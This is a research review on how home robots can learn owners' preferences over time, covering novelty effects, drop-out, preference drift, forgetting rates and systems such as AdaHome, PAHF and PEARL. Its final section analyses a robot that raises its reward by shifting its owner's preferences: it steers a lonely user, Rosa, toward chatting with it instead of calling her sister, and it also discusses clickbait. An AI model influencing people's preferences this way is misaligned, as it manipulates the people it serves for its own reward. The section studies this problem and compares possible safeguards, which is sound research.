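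In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2016), by contrast, people's evaluations fell at first and rose again after longer use. De Graaf's team analysed all 70 of their robot placements and attributed the rise to mere exposure, the tendency to like something more as it becomes familiar. An earlier study, *Sharing a life with Harvey* (de Graaf, Allouch and Klamer, 2015), gives this explanation some support. The researchers installed a social robot in older people's homes for three ten-day periods and found that familiarity raised evaluations of its usefulness, intelligence and sociability.

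But averages can also recover because dissatisfied people have left, as they did from de Graaf's interviews. Most of the drop-out came after the first month. Of the original 21 people, 17 were still taking part at one month, 13 at two months and 7 at six months. Drop-out on this scale could produce the whole pattern of a fall followed by a recovery. If all 21 had first rated the robot 6 out of 7, and after a month 14 rated it 3 and the other seven rated it 5, the average would have dropped from 6 to 3.7, then risen to 5 once the 14 left.

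Drop-out could explain the rise in the larger analysis only if people who gave up the robot also stopped filling in the questionnaires. The team's article cites a paper on one way to correct for drop-out, so they were probably aware of the problem, but no correction can remove it entirely. *Tutorial in biostatistics handling drop out in longitudinal studies* (2022) explains that any analysis of incomplete data rests on assumptions that nobody can verify. Here, those would be assumptions about what the people who left would have said if they had stayed.

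One check is to look only at people who stayed to the end. If their ratings fell and then rose, drop-out cannot be the whole explanation. Another is to keep questioning people who stop using the robot, as Fink's team did. They lost only one family, which moved abroad before the last visit. They saw no recovery in the ratings, and every average except fun fell between two and six months. This makes drop-out a more plausible explanation for the rise in de Graaf's ratings but doesn't prove it, because people may warm to a talking rabbit in a way they don't to a vacuum cleaner. Most of the people de Graaf was still interviewing at six months valued the rabbit's company more than its practical functions.

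A third possibility is that the robot had become better suited to its owners. People in de Graaf's interviews changed its settings, installed applications and removed ones they disliked. After six months, one student said she had constantly searched for better programs and that the robot was now completely adjusted to her.

These explanations have different consequences for a robot that learns. If mere exposure caused the rise, people's feelings about the same behaviour changed, and the robot should update its estimate of what they want. If the unhappy users left, nobody's preferences changed, and the robot should not treat the remaining users' ratings as typical. If people had customised the robot, they may have wanted the same thing all along and finally got it. A designer can't tell from a rising average alone which of these happened.

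### What a robot would learn from the first month

Suppose a household runs its vacuum robot 10 times a week for the first two weeks and 3 times a week after that. Its average over the first four weeks is 6.5 runs a week, more than twice its steady rate. After eight weeks the average is still 4.75, and it doesn't come within 10% of the steady rate until week 47.

The error looks worse when the robot fits a reward to these runs. Suppose the household has two chances a day to start the robot, or 14 a week, and the robot treats each as a choice between cleaning and staying put. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 10 runs out of 14 imply a reward gap of 0.92 in favour of cleaning, and 3 out of 14 imply a gap of 1.30 against it. A robot that learned only from the first fortnight would conclude that the household usually prefers to have it running, which is wrong for the rest of the year. If it pooled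 the first month, it would estimate a gap of 0.14 against cleaning, which is close to indifference and doesn't match the household's preference in either the first fortnight or the rest of the year.

In early use, a robot also learns more about whether people enjoy it and find it easy to use than about whether they find it useful. De Graaf and colleagues conclude that a home robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over at first, but has to be useful to keep them. A reward fitted to the first weeks would probably overweight whatever made the robot entertaining. Sung's participants brought the Roomba into the kitchen and sent it back to its charger just to watch it find its way. A learning robot could wrongly infer that they wanted it to dock more often.

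Some early behaviour could mislead a robot about what people dislike. In the Lausanne homes, children built walls out of furniture and other objects to keep the robot in or out of a place, and made labyrinths for it to get through, but they soon lost interest. A system that learns from changes to the home, like the one Ngui and colleagues tested, could treat a labyrinth as a set of corrections. Early reactions to accidents could also mislead a robot. The Roombas studied by Sung and colleagues broke a full-length mirror, sucked up toys and damaged furniture, but people were more forgiving in the early weeks, when they thought the robot was still learning its way around. A robot that relied on those early reactions would underestimate how much the same accident would annoy people a year later.

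Smedegaard argued in 2019 that novelty is information as well as noise. In the vacuum example, the household chose the extra runs because it wanted to watch the robot, not by mistake. A designer could represent this by adding a feature for newness, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 as the robot becomes familiar. Cleaning would then have an ordinary reward of −1.30 compared with staying put, and newness would add 2.22, which gives the 0.92 of the first fortnight.

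The robot cannot work out these two numbers separately during that fortnight, because newness stays at or near 1 and any pair that adds up to 0.92 fits the data equally well. Even a thousand runs from that period would not separate them, but a few weeks of ordinary use afterwards would begin to. The company could start with estimates based on how use declined in other homes, but these would help less with a household like the one that only began using its robot regularly in the fifth month.

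Early exploration also shows which options people know about, which a designer needs to know to apply Jeon and colleagues' formula. An owner who tried the scheduling function for a week and went back to the start button has probably chosen against scheduling, while an owner who never found the function has not. A robot that recorded what people tried in the first month could interpret their later habits much better, even if it ignored how often they did each thing.

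### Waiting, discounting and asking again

The simplest remedy is for the robot to learn only from data collected after the first two months. In the example, this would discard 38 of the 92 runs in the first half-year. It would probably discard an even larger share of unprompted feedback, since Sung's participants sent more emails and photographs in the early weeks than later.

A robot that waits to learn also behaves like any other robot of its model while people are making up their minds about it. Fink's team had the impression that some households had more or less decided after the first try. Both households that rejected the robot had given up after an initial disappointment, so a robot that waited two months would have had nothing to learn from in either home. It seems better for the robot to learn something early, even if only provisionally.

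A designer can do this by giving early data less weight, which in the Bayesian calculation means raising the probability of each early choice to a power below one. With a power of one quarter, four early choices count as much as one later choice. If the robot discounts the household's first two weeks this way, its estimate after eight weeks is 3.5 runs a week, which a plain average would not reach until week 26.

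This works well because the example assumes the designer knows when the novelty ends. If the household had kept up its 10 runs a week for four weeks and the robot had discounted only the first two weeks, the estimate after eight weeks would be 5.7, almost double the steady rate. A longer discount would guard against this but would slow learning in every other home. Counting runs instead of days might also help, since de Graaf's team think the length of each phase depends on how often and how intensively people use the technology. Counting days would have put the Atlanta household that started using its robot in month five well past its novelty period from the first run.

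The discount need not be the same for everything. Ratings of ease of use in Lausanne barely changed after the first try, and Walters and colleagues' participants settled on a distance within two sessions. An instruction to stay out of the nursery probably remains valid long after people have stopped watching the robot for fun. A sensible design might apply a heavy discount to how often people run the robot and almost none to what they forbid, although this is inferred from a few measures on different robots.

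The third option is to repeat some questions later. A robot that can reasonably ask its owner 20 questions could ask 10 in the first week and save the rest for two months later, using some of them to repeat earlier questions. If the answers match, the robot can restore full weight to the early data on that point, and if they don't, it should rely on the newer answers. Each repeated question leaves one fewer for other topics and comes when the owner has little interest in the robot. Repeat questions also reach only people who still use the robot. Since most of de Graaf's participants had no settled habits at two months, the robot should also save a few questions for the six-month mark.

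## Do people's preferences change as they live with a robot?

An owner may answer a robot's question differently when it asks again two months later, sometimes because their wishes have changed. Over those months, owners also learn what the robot can do, which can change their choices just as much.

### Five reasons for one changed choice

Suppose Ana owns the vacuum robot from the earlier example and usually picks the evening run. One Tuesday she picks the morning run instead.

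| Explanation | What happened | What she picks later |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | She tapped the wrong time | Evening, with an occasional slip |
| Passing exception | Her sister was going to sleep on the sofa that evening | Evening, once her sister has left |
| Preference that depends on context | Her choir rehearses in the flat on Tuesdays | Morning on Tuesdays, evening otherwise |
| Better understanding of the robot | She had noticed that evening runs miss the crumbs under the table | Morning, unless the robot improves |
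| Preference drift | She had come to care more about a quiet evening than a clean floor | Morning, even if the robot improves |

The robot's record of that Tuesday is the same in all five cases. If the robot also records the day of the week, a few more weeks of choices would show whether Ana made a mistake, had a guest or follows a rule for Tuesdays. More choices of the same kind would not distinguish better understanding from preference drift, because both produce a lasting switch.

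The earlier arithmetic assumed that an evening run always leaves the floor clean. Suppose Ana at first expects it to work nine times out of ten. With her weights of −1 for noise and +2 for a clean floor, the evening run is better by 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and she picks it 69% of the time. After a month, she has seen it work only four times out of ten. The difference is now 0.4 × 2 − 1 = −0.2, and she picks the evening run 45% of the time, even though her weights haven't changed.

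Her neighbour Ben has a robot that cleans the floor nine times out of ten, but crumbs bother him less than they used to, and his weight on a clean floor has fallen from 2 to 0.89. His gap is also −0.2, so his choices look the same as Ana's. The difference shows only when the manufacturer sells them both a better brush. Once Ana sees that evening runs now work nine times out of ten, she goes back to picking them 69% of the time, while Ben carries on as before because the brush barely improves his robot. A robot that had responded to Ana's switch by lowering its estimate of her weight on a clean floor would predict that she'd carry on like Ben.

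### Plans and old habits

People's plans for a robot are a poor guide to how they will use it. Before delivery, the households that Sung and colleagues studied vacuumed about once a week on average and planned to increase this to every day, with hardly any work. One household marked all three floors for cleaning, except the garage, but later ran its Roomba only in the busiest rooms. Another expected the robot to replace most of its vacuuming but ended up using it to clean particular spots.

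The researchers attribute this to technical limits. The robot could not map a house, so people learned to run it in one room at a time and rotate the rooms. That is consistent with people coming to understand the robot better, but it doesn't rule out a change in what they wanted, because the first drawing recorded their expectations and the later ones recorded use. Nobody seems to have asked the household with three floors after six months whether it still wanted every floor cleaned.

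One man in the same study is a clearer case. Before the robot came, he said he would rather not use one if he had to clear the floor for it. He stopped using it after a few runs because he had to pick up clutter each time. His behaviour changed completely, but the preference he had stated predicted the change. A robot would have learned more by asking him what he would put up with than by asking where he wanted it to clean.

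Households' old cleaning habits predicted their use of the robot no better than their plans did. Fink and colleagues sorted their nine households by how much effort they put into cleaning, expecting this to affect how they used the robot. Of the two households that hardly cleaned at all, one adopted the robot and the other rejected it, and the two that cleaned almost obsessively split the same way. Of the five in between, one adopted the robot and four used it now and then. A man who vacuumed once a month, when his phone reminded him, ended up running the robot every day. A family that vacuumed daily tried it a few times and then refused to use it.

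Nine households are too few to rule out a weak link between cleaning habits and robot use. Still, a robot that started from its owners' existing schedule would have predicted its own use very badly in both of those homes. The households' habits would also have been a poor guide to where they would use the robot. The bathroom accounted for 35% of the ordinary vacuum cleaner's jobs, more than any other room, but only 2% of the robot's, because people feared that wet spots would damage the robot.

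The man's daily use of the robot doesn't necessarily mean he cares more about clean floors than he used to. Suppose a day's dirt bothers him by 1, half an hour of vacuuming by 20, and starting the robot by 0.5. He would then go weeks without vacuuming but run the robot every day. How often he vacuumed depended on how much he disliked vacuuming as well as how much he disliked dirt, and only his dislike of dirt still applies when a robot does the work.

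There is some evidence that a robot can raise people's standards. One mother in Atlanta told Sung and colleagues that the robot kept her floors so clean that she wanted the rest of the house to match, and she began major cleaning throughout. This could be preference drift, possibly caused by the robot. A woman in Lausanne cleared away magazines that had stood in her living room for more than two years because she felt sorry for the robot when it kept bumping into them. She said she had already been thinking of tidying them up, but it had never seemed urgent. The robot gave her a reason to act on a wish she already had, and the same may be true of the mother in Atlanta.

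### Finding out what to ask for

People also take time to find out what they can ask for when a robot has more settings than a Roomba. In de Graaf and colleagues' interviews about their talking rabbit, adapting it to personal taste made up 3% of the experiences people described at two weeks and 11% at one month. The number of experiences per interview varied, but the count of these changes also rose, from about 0.6 per interview at two weeks to 2.6 at one month, and stayed above two after that. People scheduled weather forecasts, added spoken greetings or cut the rabbit's chatter to a minimum, and one woman swapped its white ears for black ones.

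The interviewers' phase-based questions may have contributed to the rise, but otherwise it fits people learning about the robot better than their wishes changing. One man said the rabbit had annoyed him at night until he learned he could silence it. He presumably wanted to sleep from the first night, but in a log of his settings, a preference for silence would appear only some days after delivery.

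A learning robot could therefore treat someone's first change to a setting differently from later ones. The owner didn't choose the factory setting, so changing it is weak evidence that their preferences have changed. If they set the forecast for seven o'clock, keep it there for three months and then move it to nine, that is much stronger evidence, although a new job could also explain the move.

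The Swedish trial of the care robot Hobbit is weaker evidence of changing preferences than it first seems, because most of what Frennert and colleagues describe is seven women discovering what Hobbit could do. The women had expected something like a butler and wanted to hold conversations with it. When it misunderstood them, most tried other voices, dialects and wordings before falling back on the touch screen. The researchers write that the participants' needs and wants evolved during the trial, and they give this as a reason to keep improving a robot while people are testing it.

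The women gradually replaced spoken commands with touch when using Hobbit, but they still wanted a robot they could talk to. A system learning from Hobbit's log could easily have concluded that they had come to prefer the screen. The researchers also compared the women's beliefs about robots before, during and after the trial, and found no significant change. The women kept their high hopes for future robots even though this one had disappointed them. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the women came to understand this robot better than it is that they changed what they wanted from robots in general.

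### Repeating the same choice

Two studies tracked preferences more directly, by putting people in much the same situation several times. Neither took place in the participants' own homes.

In *Living with Robots*, Koay, Syrdal and colleagues (2007) followed 12 university staff and students through eight sessions over five weeks in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, which is more homelike than a laboratory. In weeks 1, 2 and 5, participants pressed a button when a robot driving towards them had come close enough. The researchers included the week 2 session to check that people answered consistently and to control for novelty.

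The average preferred distance was 565 millimetres in week 1, 570 in week 2 and 514 in week 5. The first two averages are so close that random error seems small, which makes the later drop of 56 millimetres more believable. But with only 12 people, the change over time fell just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.07). A drop this late also conflicts with the quick adjustment that Walters and colleagues found.

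The robot's task had a clearer effect than time on how close people let it come. The same 12 people let it come to 499 millimetres when they had to look into cups on its tray, but stopped it at 583 millimetres when it was only passing through, a statistically significant difference. A robot that learned a comfortable distance while serving drinks and kept to it while crossing the room would come about eight centimetres too close.

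The reason for the drop by week 5 is also unclear. In half of the approaches, the button only recorded the person's preference, and the robot kept coming until it was 12 centimetres away. After several sessions, people had good reason to believe that it would stop. They may have wanted the same margin of safety throughout and found that they needed less space to get it, or they may have become comfortable with a robot nearby. The apparent effect of malfunctions in Walters and colleagues' study suggests that trust in the robot explains at least part of the drop.

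In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) had six blind people walk through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot once a week for three weeks. When people or objects blocked the way, the participants could speak up themselves or press a button to have the robot ask. The table shows how often they had the robot ask, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages and alert totals.

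| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| P2 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 8 | 25 of 27 |
| P3 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| P4 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 7 | 8 of 8 |
| P5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| P6 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 11 |

Averaged over the six people, the share rose from 48% in week 1 to 77% in week 2 and stayed there. The participants also agreed more strongly each week that the robot should do the asking, a statistically significant trend. However, in weeks 2 and 3 the researchers reminded them of their earlier answers and asked whether their views had changed, which may have encouraged them to report a change.

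Participants' choices followed different patterns that the average does not show. P1 had always wanted to do the same things as sighted people and saw no need for the robot's help in week 1. In week 2 the museum was crowded and noisy and people often could not hear him, so he let the robot speak. In week 3 he went back to asking people himself, which fits a preference that depends on context. P6 explained that she was so used to asking people to move that at first she had not thought of using the robot, so her change came from learning what it was for. P4 finds it hard to speak to strangers and left every request to the robot from the start.

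P5 is the best candidate for a real change in preference. He said he had grown used to the robot, trusted it more and preferred to let it handle these encounters. But trust is partly a belief about how well the robot works, so even his case is not clearly a change in preference alone. The situations also varied from week to week. The staged obstacle was a foam block in week 1, two suitcases in week 2 and a pushchair with a man beside it in week 3, and no one could control the real crowds.

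If a guide robot had fitted one upward trend to all six people, it would have served P1 badly in week 3, when he wanted to speak for himself seven times out of eight. Because each person made so few choices, the robot would have done better to record the noise level than to estimate a rate of change.

### Four years with a reading robot

The longest study gives the best evidence that preferences change. Zhao and McEwen followed up after four years with families who had a tabletop robot that reads picture books aloud to preschoolers. The families reported that use fell sharply after the first year and then settled at a low level. Eight children called the robot a friend or part of the family, 11 families valued it as a keepsake, and 14 families had given it some place in their routines, such as playing music or telling bedtime stories to a younger child. One eight-year-old said that she was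 now the teacher and the robot was her student.

The main change was that the children had learned to read and no longer needed the lessons, however well the robot gave them. Some families also discovered new uses for the robot, but it is hard to attribute all of the changes in preference to understanding it better.

Whether this counts as preference drift depends partly on which features the designer chooses. If the reward function includes whether the child can already read, the weights can stay fixed for four years, and the family's preference depends on context. Without that feature, the same history looks like drift. The distinction hardly matters for an only child, since children don't forget how to read, but it matters a lot when a younger sibling turns four. A robot that had learned that the family was tired of reading lessons would then have to learn the opposite again.

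The follow-up relied on memory, which seriously weakens the study as a measure of change. In 2025, the researchers asked the children to draw both how they had used the robot at age five and how they used it now. Fifteen families described a path from novelty through normal use to nostalgia, but Zhao and McEwen caution that these accounts rest on recall. Parents who see the robot on a shelf beside their child's first books may well remember more affection than they felt at the time.

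Even so, the families' accounts show that a robot could badly underestimate how much a family values it if it judged by use. When one family's robot ran out of battery, a boy cried that they had killed it, and his mother kept it charged from then on. A system that counted reading sessions would have estimated that this family had almost no interest in the robot.

### How much drift have researchers shown?

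The home studies have shown very little about whether preferences change, apart from children outgrowing a robot made for preschoolers. Most of the questions they repeated were about the robot, such as how useful it was, or about what people had done with it. A usefulness rating can fall because the robot disappointed someone, even if that person's preferences have not changed. None of the main home studies offered the same people the same choice at the start and again months later, under similar conditions. The gap extends beyond homes. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026), a study of a robot in a public place, notes that little research follows the same individuals through repeated encounters with a robot.

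Six months is too short to show that people's preferences are stable, and people who fall ill, retire or have a baby will probably want different things from a robot. But when behaviour shifts in the first few months, designers have more reason, on this evidence, to suspect that owners have learned something about the robot than that their wishes have changed. Algorithms that track drift need a way to distinguish the two, or they will adjust the wrong thing.

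To separate the five explanations, a study would need to ask about results as well as about the robot. Researchers could ask Ana and Ben whether they would rather have a noisy evening and a clean floor or a quiet evening and crumbs, and then ask how often they expect an evening run to leave the floor clean. Ana's expectation would fall from nine times in ten to four in ten, but she would keep choosing the noisy, clean evening about 73% of the time. Ben would choose it less often, falling from 73% to 47%, even though his expectation would not change.

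Asking each question twice within a week would give an estimate of random error. Asking it on evenings with and without visitors would show whether answers vary with context, and a button marked "just for today" would let people mark many of the exceptions. The researchers would then repeat all of these measurements after two months, six months and a year, including with people who had stopped using the robot.

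Random assignment would make the results more convincing. Half of the households could receive a thorough demonstration on delivery, including everything the robot does badly. If learning explains most of the change in preferences, their first choices should look like the other households' later ones. Another group could wait six months for its robot and answer the same questions about noise and crumbs, which would show how much preferences change without a robot in the house.

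Researchers have already used parts of this design. *Integrating Constrained Experiments in Long-Term Human–Robot Interaction Using Task- and Scenario-Based Prototyping* (Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2015) describes controlled tests built into eight weeks of robot use by 12 people, again in the Robot House. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had shared their feelings with a chatbot became more likely to choose one over a human the next time. The researchers had asked straight after the conversation, and the effect might have been short-lived, so they ran a month-long study with daily use. They randomly assigned people to talk to the chatbot about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

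The main obstacle is collecting enough answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like Ben's from 73% to 47%, researchers would need about 52 answers before the change and 52 after it. Few people would answer the same question about crumbs that many times. Thirty households could supply enough answers by giving two each at every visit, but only if most of them changed in the same direction, which the six people in the museum did not do.

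## How can a learner follow preferences that change, and avoid causing the change?

A home robot has to act long before it has enough answers to tell a lasting change in its owner's preferences from a passing exception. If it holds on to what it has learned, it may keep following preferences its owner no longer has, but if it adapts quickly, one unusual week can overwrite a preference that has lasted for months. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity trade-off. Adapting is also difficult because the robot's own behaviour may be changing what its owner wants.

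### Forgetting at a fixed rate

Suppose an owner chooses each day between two cleaning times, A and B. She picks A for 40 days and then switches to B for good. A learner that gives every choice equal weight will favour A until she has picked B 41 times, almost six weeks after she changed her mind.

A common remedy is to discount older choices. Each time a new choice arrives, the learner multiplies the weight of every earlier one by a fixed factor, such as 0.95. After the first 40 days, the daily choices of A have a total weight of only 17.4. B takes the lead after 13 daily choices, when its total reaches 9.7 and A's has fallen to 8.9.

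The same factor causes errors if the owner hasn't changed. Suppose she picks B for 14 days only because a friend who works nights is staying. The discounting learner favours A for the first 13 days of the visit, B on the last day, and B for two more days after the friend has gone. It is wrong on 15 of those 16 days, one more than the learner that never forgets.

A lower factor makes the estimate adapt faster but also makes it noisier, because fewer choices contribute to it. The last column of this table assumes an owner who picks A 73% of the time and never changes.

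| Factor | Choices of B before B leads | Standard error of the estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 41 | 2 points after a year, and still shrinking |
| 0.98 | 22 | 4 points, however long she owns the robot |
| 0.95 | 13 | 7 points |
| 0.80 | 4 | 15 points |

With a factor of 0.80, the learner would favour B on roughly 7% of days by chance. No single factor works for both the lasting switch and the friend's visit, because both produce the same choices for the first two weeks.

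Lim, Li and Stein (2026), in *AdaHome*, describe an assistant that discounts by age in days. It controls lights, heaters and other devices in response to requests such as "movie night", as follows:

1. A small language model reduces the request to its intent, so that "movie night" and "let's watch a movie" count as nearly the same request.
2. The assistant finds up to ten earlier requests with a similar intent.
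3. It gives more weight to closer matches and to recent ones, with the weight halving about every seven days.
4. The weighted share of those occasions on which a lamp was on becomes the probability that it should be on now.
5. The owner confirms or corrects the plan, and the assistant stores the result.

Lim's team sensibly tested stable routines, temporary deviations and lasting shifts separately, because a single average would hide the trade-off. They wrote 30 sequences of eight requests each. AdaHome kept to a stable routine 87.5% of the time, returned to the old preference after 80% of the temporary deviations, and adopted the new preference in every lasting shift. A comparison system, which looked up past preferences and added them to the language model's instructions, scored 52.5%, 10% and 30%. When the comparison system did adapt, it did so slightly sooner than AdaHome, in 2.0 requests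 rather than 2.6.

These differences are large, but the test was small. If the researchers split the sequences evenly, 80% means eight out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%. Any deviation that fits within eight requests is also short. If AdaHome's decay applied to all the choices in the 40-day example, B would lead after seven days, so a week-long visit would flip the estimate. After three weeks away from home, two unusual choices would be enough to flip it.

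The way the assistant groups requests also affects the trade-off. When Lim and colleagues removed the first step and compared the raw wording, recovery from deviations rose to 90%, but success with lasting shifts fell to 70%. An exception made under the name "cinema mode" disrupted "movie night" less, but a lasting shift under one name took longer to reach the other.

### Letting mistakes trigger the change

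A learner can wait for a mistake before revising what it has stored, instead of forgetting at a steady rate. Liang and colleagues' system, PAHF, keeps short written notes about each user, such as a favourite drink. When PAHF receives a request, it looks for a relevant note, asks a question if the request is ambiguous and no note covers it, and then acts. If the result is wrong, the user corrects it, and a language model checks whether the correction contains a preference worth storing. The system then rewrites an existing note if the new information is similar enough to it, and otherwise adds a new one.

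In the paper's example, the robot learns that Kate likes Coke and brings her one when she is sleepy. She says that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and the robot stores that preference with its condition. Later it brings her tea again and learns that she has switched to coffee. The robot can tell from her explanations whether her preference depends on context or has changed, which it cannot tell from a tally of her choices.

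Liang's team also proved that if a user's preferences switch a limited number of times and requests are otherwise clear, a system that updates after its first mistake makes at most about one mistake per switch. A system that never learns from corrections can keep getting a fixed share of all requests wrong, because it has no way to detect the switch.

They tested this with language models playing the users, 40 of them in a simulated home or office and 20 in an online shop. The systems learned each user's preferences and took a test, after which the researchers swapped every user's profile for an altered one and repeated both stages. These are the percentages of test requests that each system got right:

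| System | Home or office, before the swap | After | Shopping, before the swap | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

Scores before and after the swap are hard to compare, since even the system without a memory improved by 12.5 points on the home and office tasks. After the swap, the system that only asked questions did worse on those tasks than the system without a memory, because it had confident notes and so did not ask. This supports repeating some questions after a few months, even when the robot is confident of the answers. Corrections alone did about as well on those tasks after the swap as corrections and questions together, so the main benefit of asking first there was fewer early mistakes.

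Real users may be much less helpful than the simulated ones, who told the system when it was wrong and what they wanted instead. An owner whose sister is asleep on the sofa may just say "morning, please" without explaining why, and PAHF could then rewrite a note that was correct. PAHF also learns nothing if she stays silent.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses ratings instead of spoken corrections, and tries to forget only what is out of date. If an owner has become more sensitive to noise, a robot should become less certain of what it has learned about noise but keep what it has learned about crumbs. Discounting every old observation would make it less certain about both.

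PEARL predicts the person's rating of each option and tracks its uncertainty about different combinations of features. It adds an uncertainty bonus to each predicted rating and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for people whose recent ratings it predicted badly. Each new rating reduces the uncertainty about the features involved. If the prediction was further off than usual for that person, PEARL restores some of that uncertainty in proportion to the square of the error, so it tries more alternatives involving those features. Its running average of errors gives 70% of the weight to the latest error, so PEARL reacts to a single surprising rating, whether it came from a lasting change in preferences or a bad mood.

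The researchers tested PEARL on chatbot answers that 1,500 people had rated, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. To simulate a change in preferences, they reversed all of some people's ratings, so that the best answer became the worst. With half the people reversed, PEARL's average rating was 0.641. A similar learner that always picked the answer with the best predicted rating reached 0.601, and the best method that discarded data at a fixed age reached 0.560. A model that stopped learning before the change scored 0.541, no better than picking at random. When nobody's ratings were reversed, PEARL's ability to adapt lowered its score very little (0.681 against 0.684).

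Those results came after ten passes through the same conversations, but a robot in a home would go through each conversation only once. After one pass, PEARL did worse than the simpler learner by 0.013 with a quarter of the people reversed. With half reversed, it led by 0.004, which could easily have been chance. It had a clear lead, of 0.047, only with three quarters reversed.

Selective forgetting also contributed less than the headline result suggests. It added 0.025 when half the people changed abruptly, but only about 0.002 when a quarter changed abruptly or three quarters changed gradually. Reversing all of a person's ratings is also a poor test of the case that motivated the method, where someone changes their mind about one thing but not another.

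### Do preferences settle after a change?

The gradual version of the test changed people's ratings over three passes and then held them fixed. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy did not test preferences that keep changing, because they consider constant change unrealistic and think people's preferences settle after a transition.

Field studies partly support this premise, since most households with robot vacuums settled into a pattern of use within months. But steady use does not show that preferences have stopped changing, and the needs of the children with the reading robot kept changing for years. A care robot's user may also slowly lose strength or eyesight without reaching a new plateau. The premise is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner's first year, but nobody has shown that it holds for robots whose users are growing up or becoming frail.

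PAHF, AdaHome and PEARL all simulated the changes in preference. Their experimenters therefore knew the right answer at every step, which no field researcher does, but they also decided what a change looks like. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes a more careful way to script a change. About 10% of its simulated users never change, so false alarms can be measured. The others change either openly or with little outward sign, and the old preference sometimes remains acceptable. At least three later conversations must involve the changed preference, because otherwise a system could ignore the change without being penalized.

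The tests of PAHF, AdaHome and PEARL did not include anyone like Ana, who stopped choosing evening runs because they kept missing crumbs. All three systems would probably treat her switch as a new preference. That would work well enough until the robot got a better brush, and then the systems would have to wait for her to choose, correct or rate differently.

### When the robot gains by changing its owner

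So far the robot has only responded to changes in preferences. Suppose it can also cause them. Rosa lives alone and has a social robot. Each evening, it can either offer to ring her sister or chat with her itself. At first she values a call at 2 and a chat at −1. After an evening of chat, she values a chat at 3 and a call at 0. A call or a quiet evening changes her preferences back. Nobody's preferences change this fast, but this assumption keeps the arithmetic short.

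If the robot offers calls for 30 evenings, Rosa's satisfaction adds up to 60. If it chats every evening, she dislikes the first chat and enjoys the other 29, for a total of 86. A robot that plans a month ahead to maximise her satisfaction will therefore chat. It only has to predict accurately that her ratings will rise; it doesn't have to intend to manipulate her. Over three evenings, calls would give the higher total, 6 to 5. Chatting gives the higher total only when the robot plans for at least five evenings.

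Micah Carroll and colleagues set out this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their model gives a person a state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the surroundings, and each value of θ has its own reward function:

R_θ(situation, action, next situation)

An evening of chat therefore has a reward of −1 if Rosa prefers her sister and 3 if she prefers the robot. With the first preference, she would score a month of calls at 60 and a month of chat at −30, and with the second, she would score them at 0 and 90. No plan is best under both, so the designer has to decide which preference counts, and more data about Rosa would not settle that.

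The paper compares eight possible answers, and finds that each can either permit unwanted influence or make the robot too cautious to be useful. Here they are applied to Rosa:

| Whose judgement counts | What the robot does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa as she is each evening | Chats | The robot gains by changing her |
| Rosa at the end of the month | Chats | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
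| Rosa on the day of delivery | Offers calls | The robot may hold her to wishes she has outgrown |
| Rosa as she would have become without the robot | Offers calls | It gives up on helping her to change for the better |
| Rosa each evening, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the robot | Offers calls | It rules out welcome influence too |
| Rosa tonight, with no planning ahead | Offers calls | It allows influence that pleases her at once |
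| A version of Rosa that someone has picked as the right one | Depends on the version | Somebody has to pick |
| Every Rosa the robot could bring about, none of whom may do worse than with an inactive robot | Offers calls, or mixes calls and chat | Sometimes the robot can do nothing at all |

Relying on the owner's first wishes works in this example, but it can fail when those wishes are temporary. If the robot had arrived just after Rosa quarrelled with her sister, when she wanted no calls, it would have kept steering her away from the phone after they had made up. Retraining the robot every few months might not help, because by then it could have prolonged the quarrel, and Rosa would again say she wanted no calls. Following first wishes can also make people miserable. An owner who asks a robot to get her up at five every morning to run may come to hate the routine, and a robot that scores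 each morning by her original request would keep waking her.

A ban on influencing preferences would be too strict for many robots. A reading robot that was not allowed to affect a child's preferences at all could not teach the child anything.

Planning less far ahead helps in Rosa's case, because the robot's plan ends before the evenings when influencing her would be rewarded. It does not prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but makes people trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A short-sighted system shows clickbait, but would stop if it planned far enough ahead to account for the lost trust. A home robot that interrupts people with amusing tricks could have the same problem.

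Carroll's team's own proposal is that no version of Rosa may do worse than she would with an inactive robot. It is the most attractive of the eight because it allows influence that every version of her would welcome. But if the robot could only chat, it would have to stay silent for the month, since the first Rosa counts every chat as a loss. If it can also offer calls, the rule allows a month of 30 calls, but it also allows one of ten calls and 20 chats, because the ten calls are worth 20 to the first Rosa, which exactly offsets her loss from the chats. The rule gives no reason to prefer either month, so a designer would still have to choose.

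The discount factor partly determines whether the robot follows Rosa's earlier or later preferences. A learner that never forgets gives her early wishes the most weight for a long time, while one with a factor of 0.80 relies almost entirely on what she wanted in the past week. Designers usually choose the factor for accuracy, but when the robot itself affects preferences, they are also choosing whether to favor her earlier preferences or the ones the robot helped shape.

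### Influence without a plan

A robot can shift someone's preferences without planning ahead. Suppose Rosa's sister goes on holiday for a fortnight, and Rosa chats with the robot instead of calling her. With a factor of 0.95, the robot would favour chat by the last evening, even after 40 earlier evenings of calls. When the sister comes home, the robot suggests a chat first. If a few more evenings make Rosa fonder of chatting with it, her next choices will match the robot's estimate, and she may never go back to calling as often.

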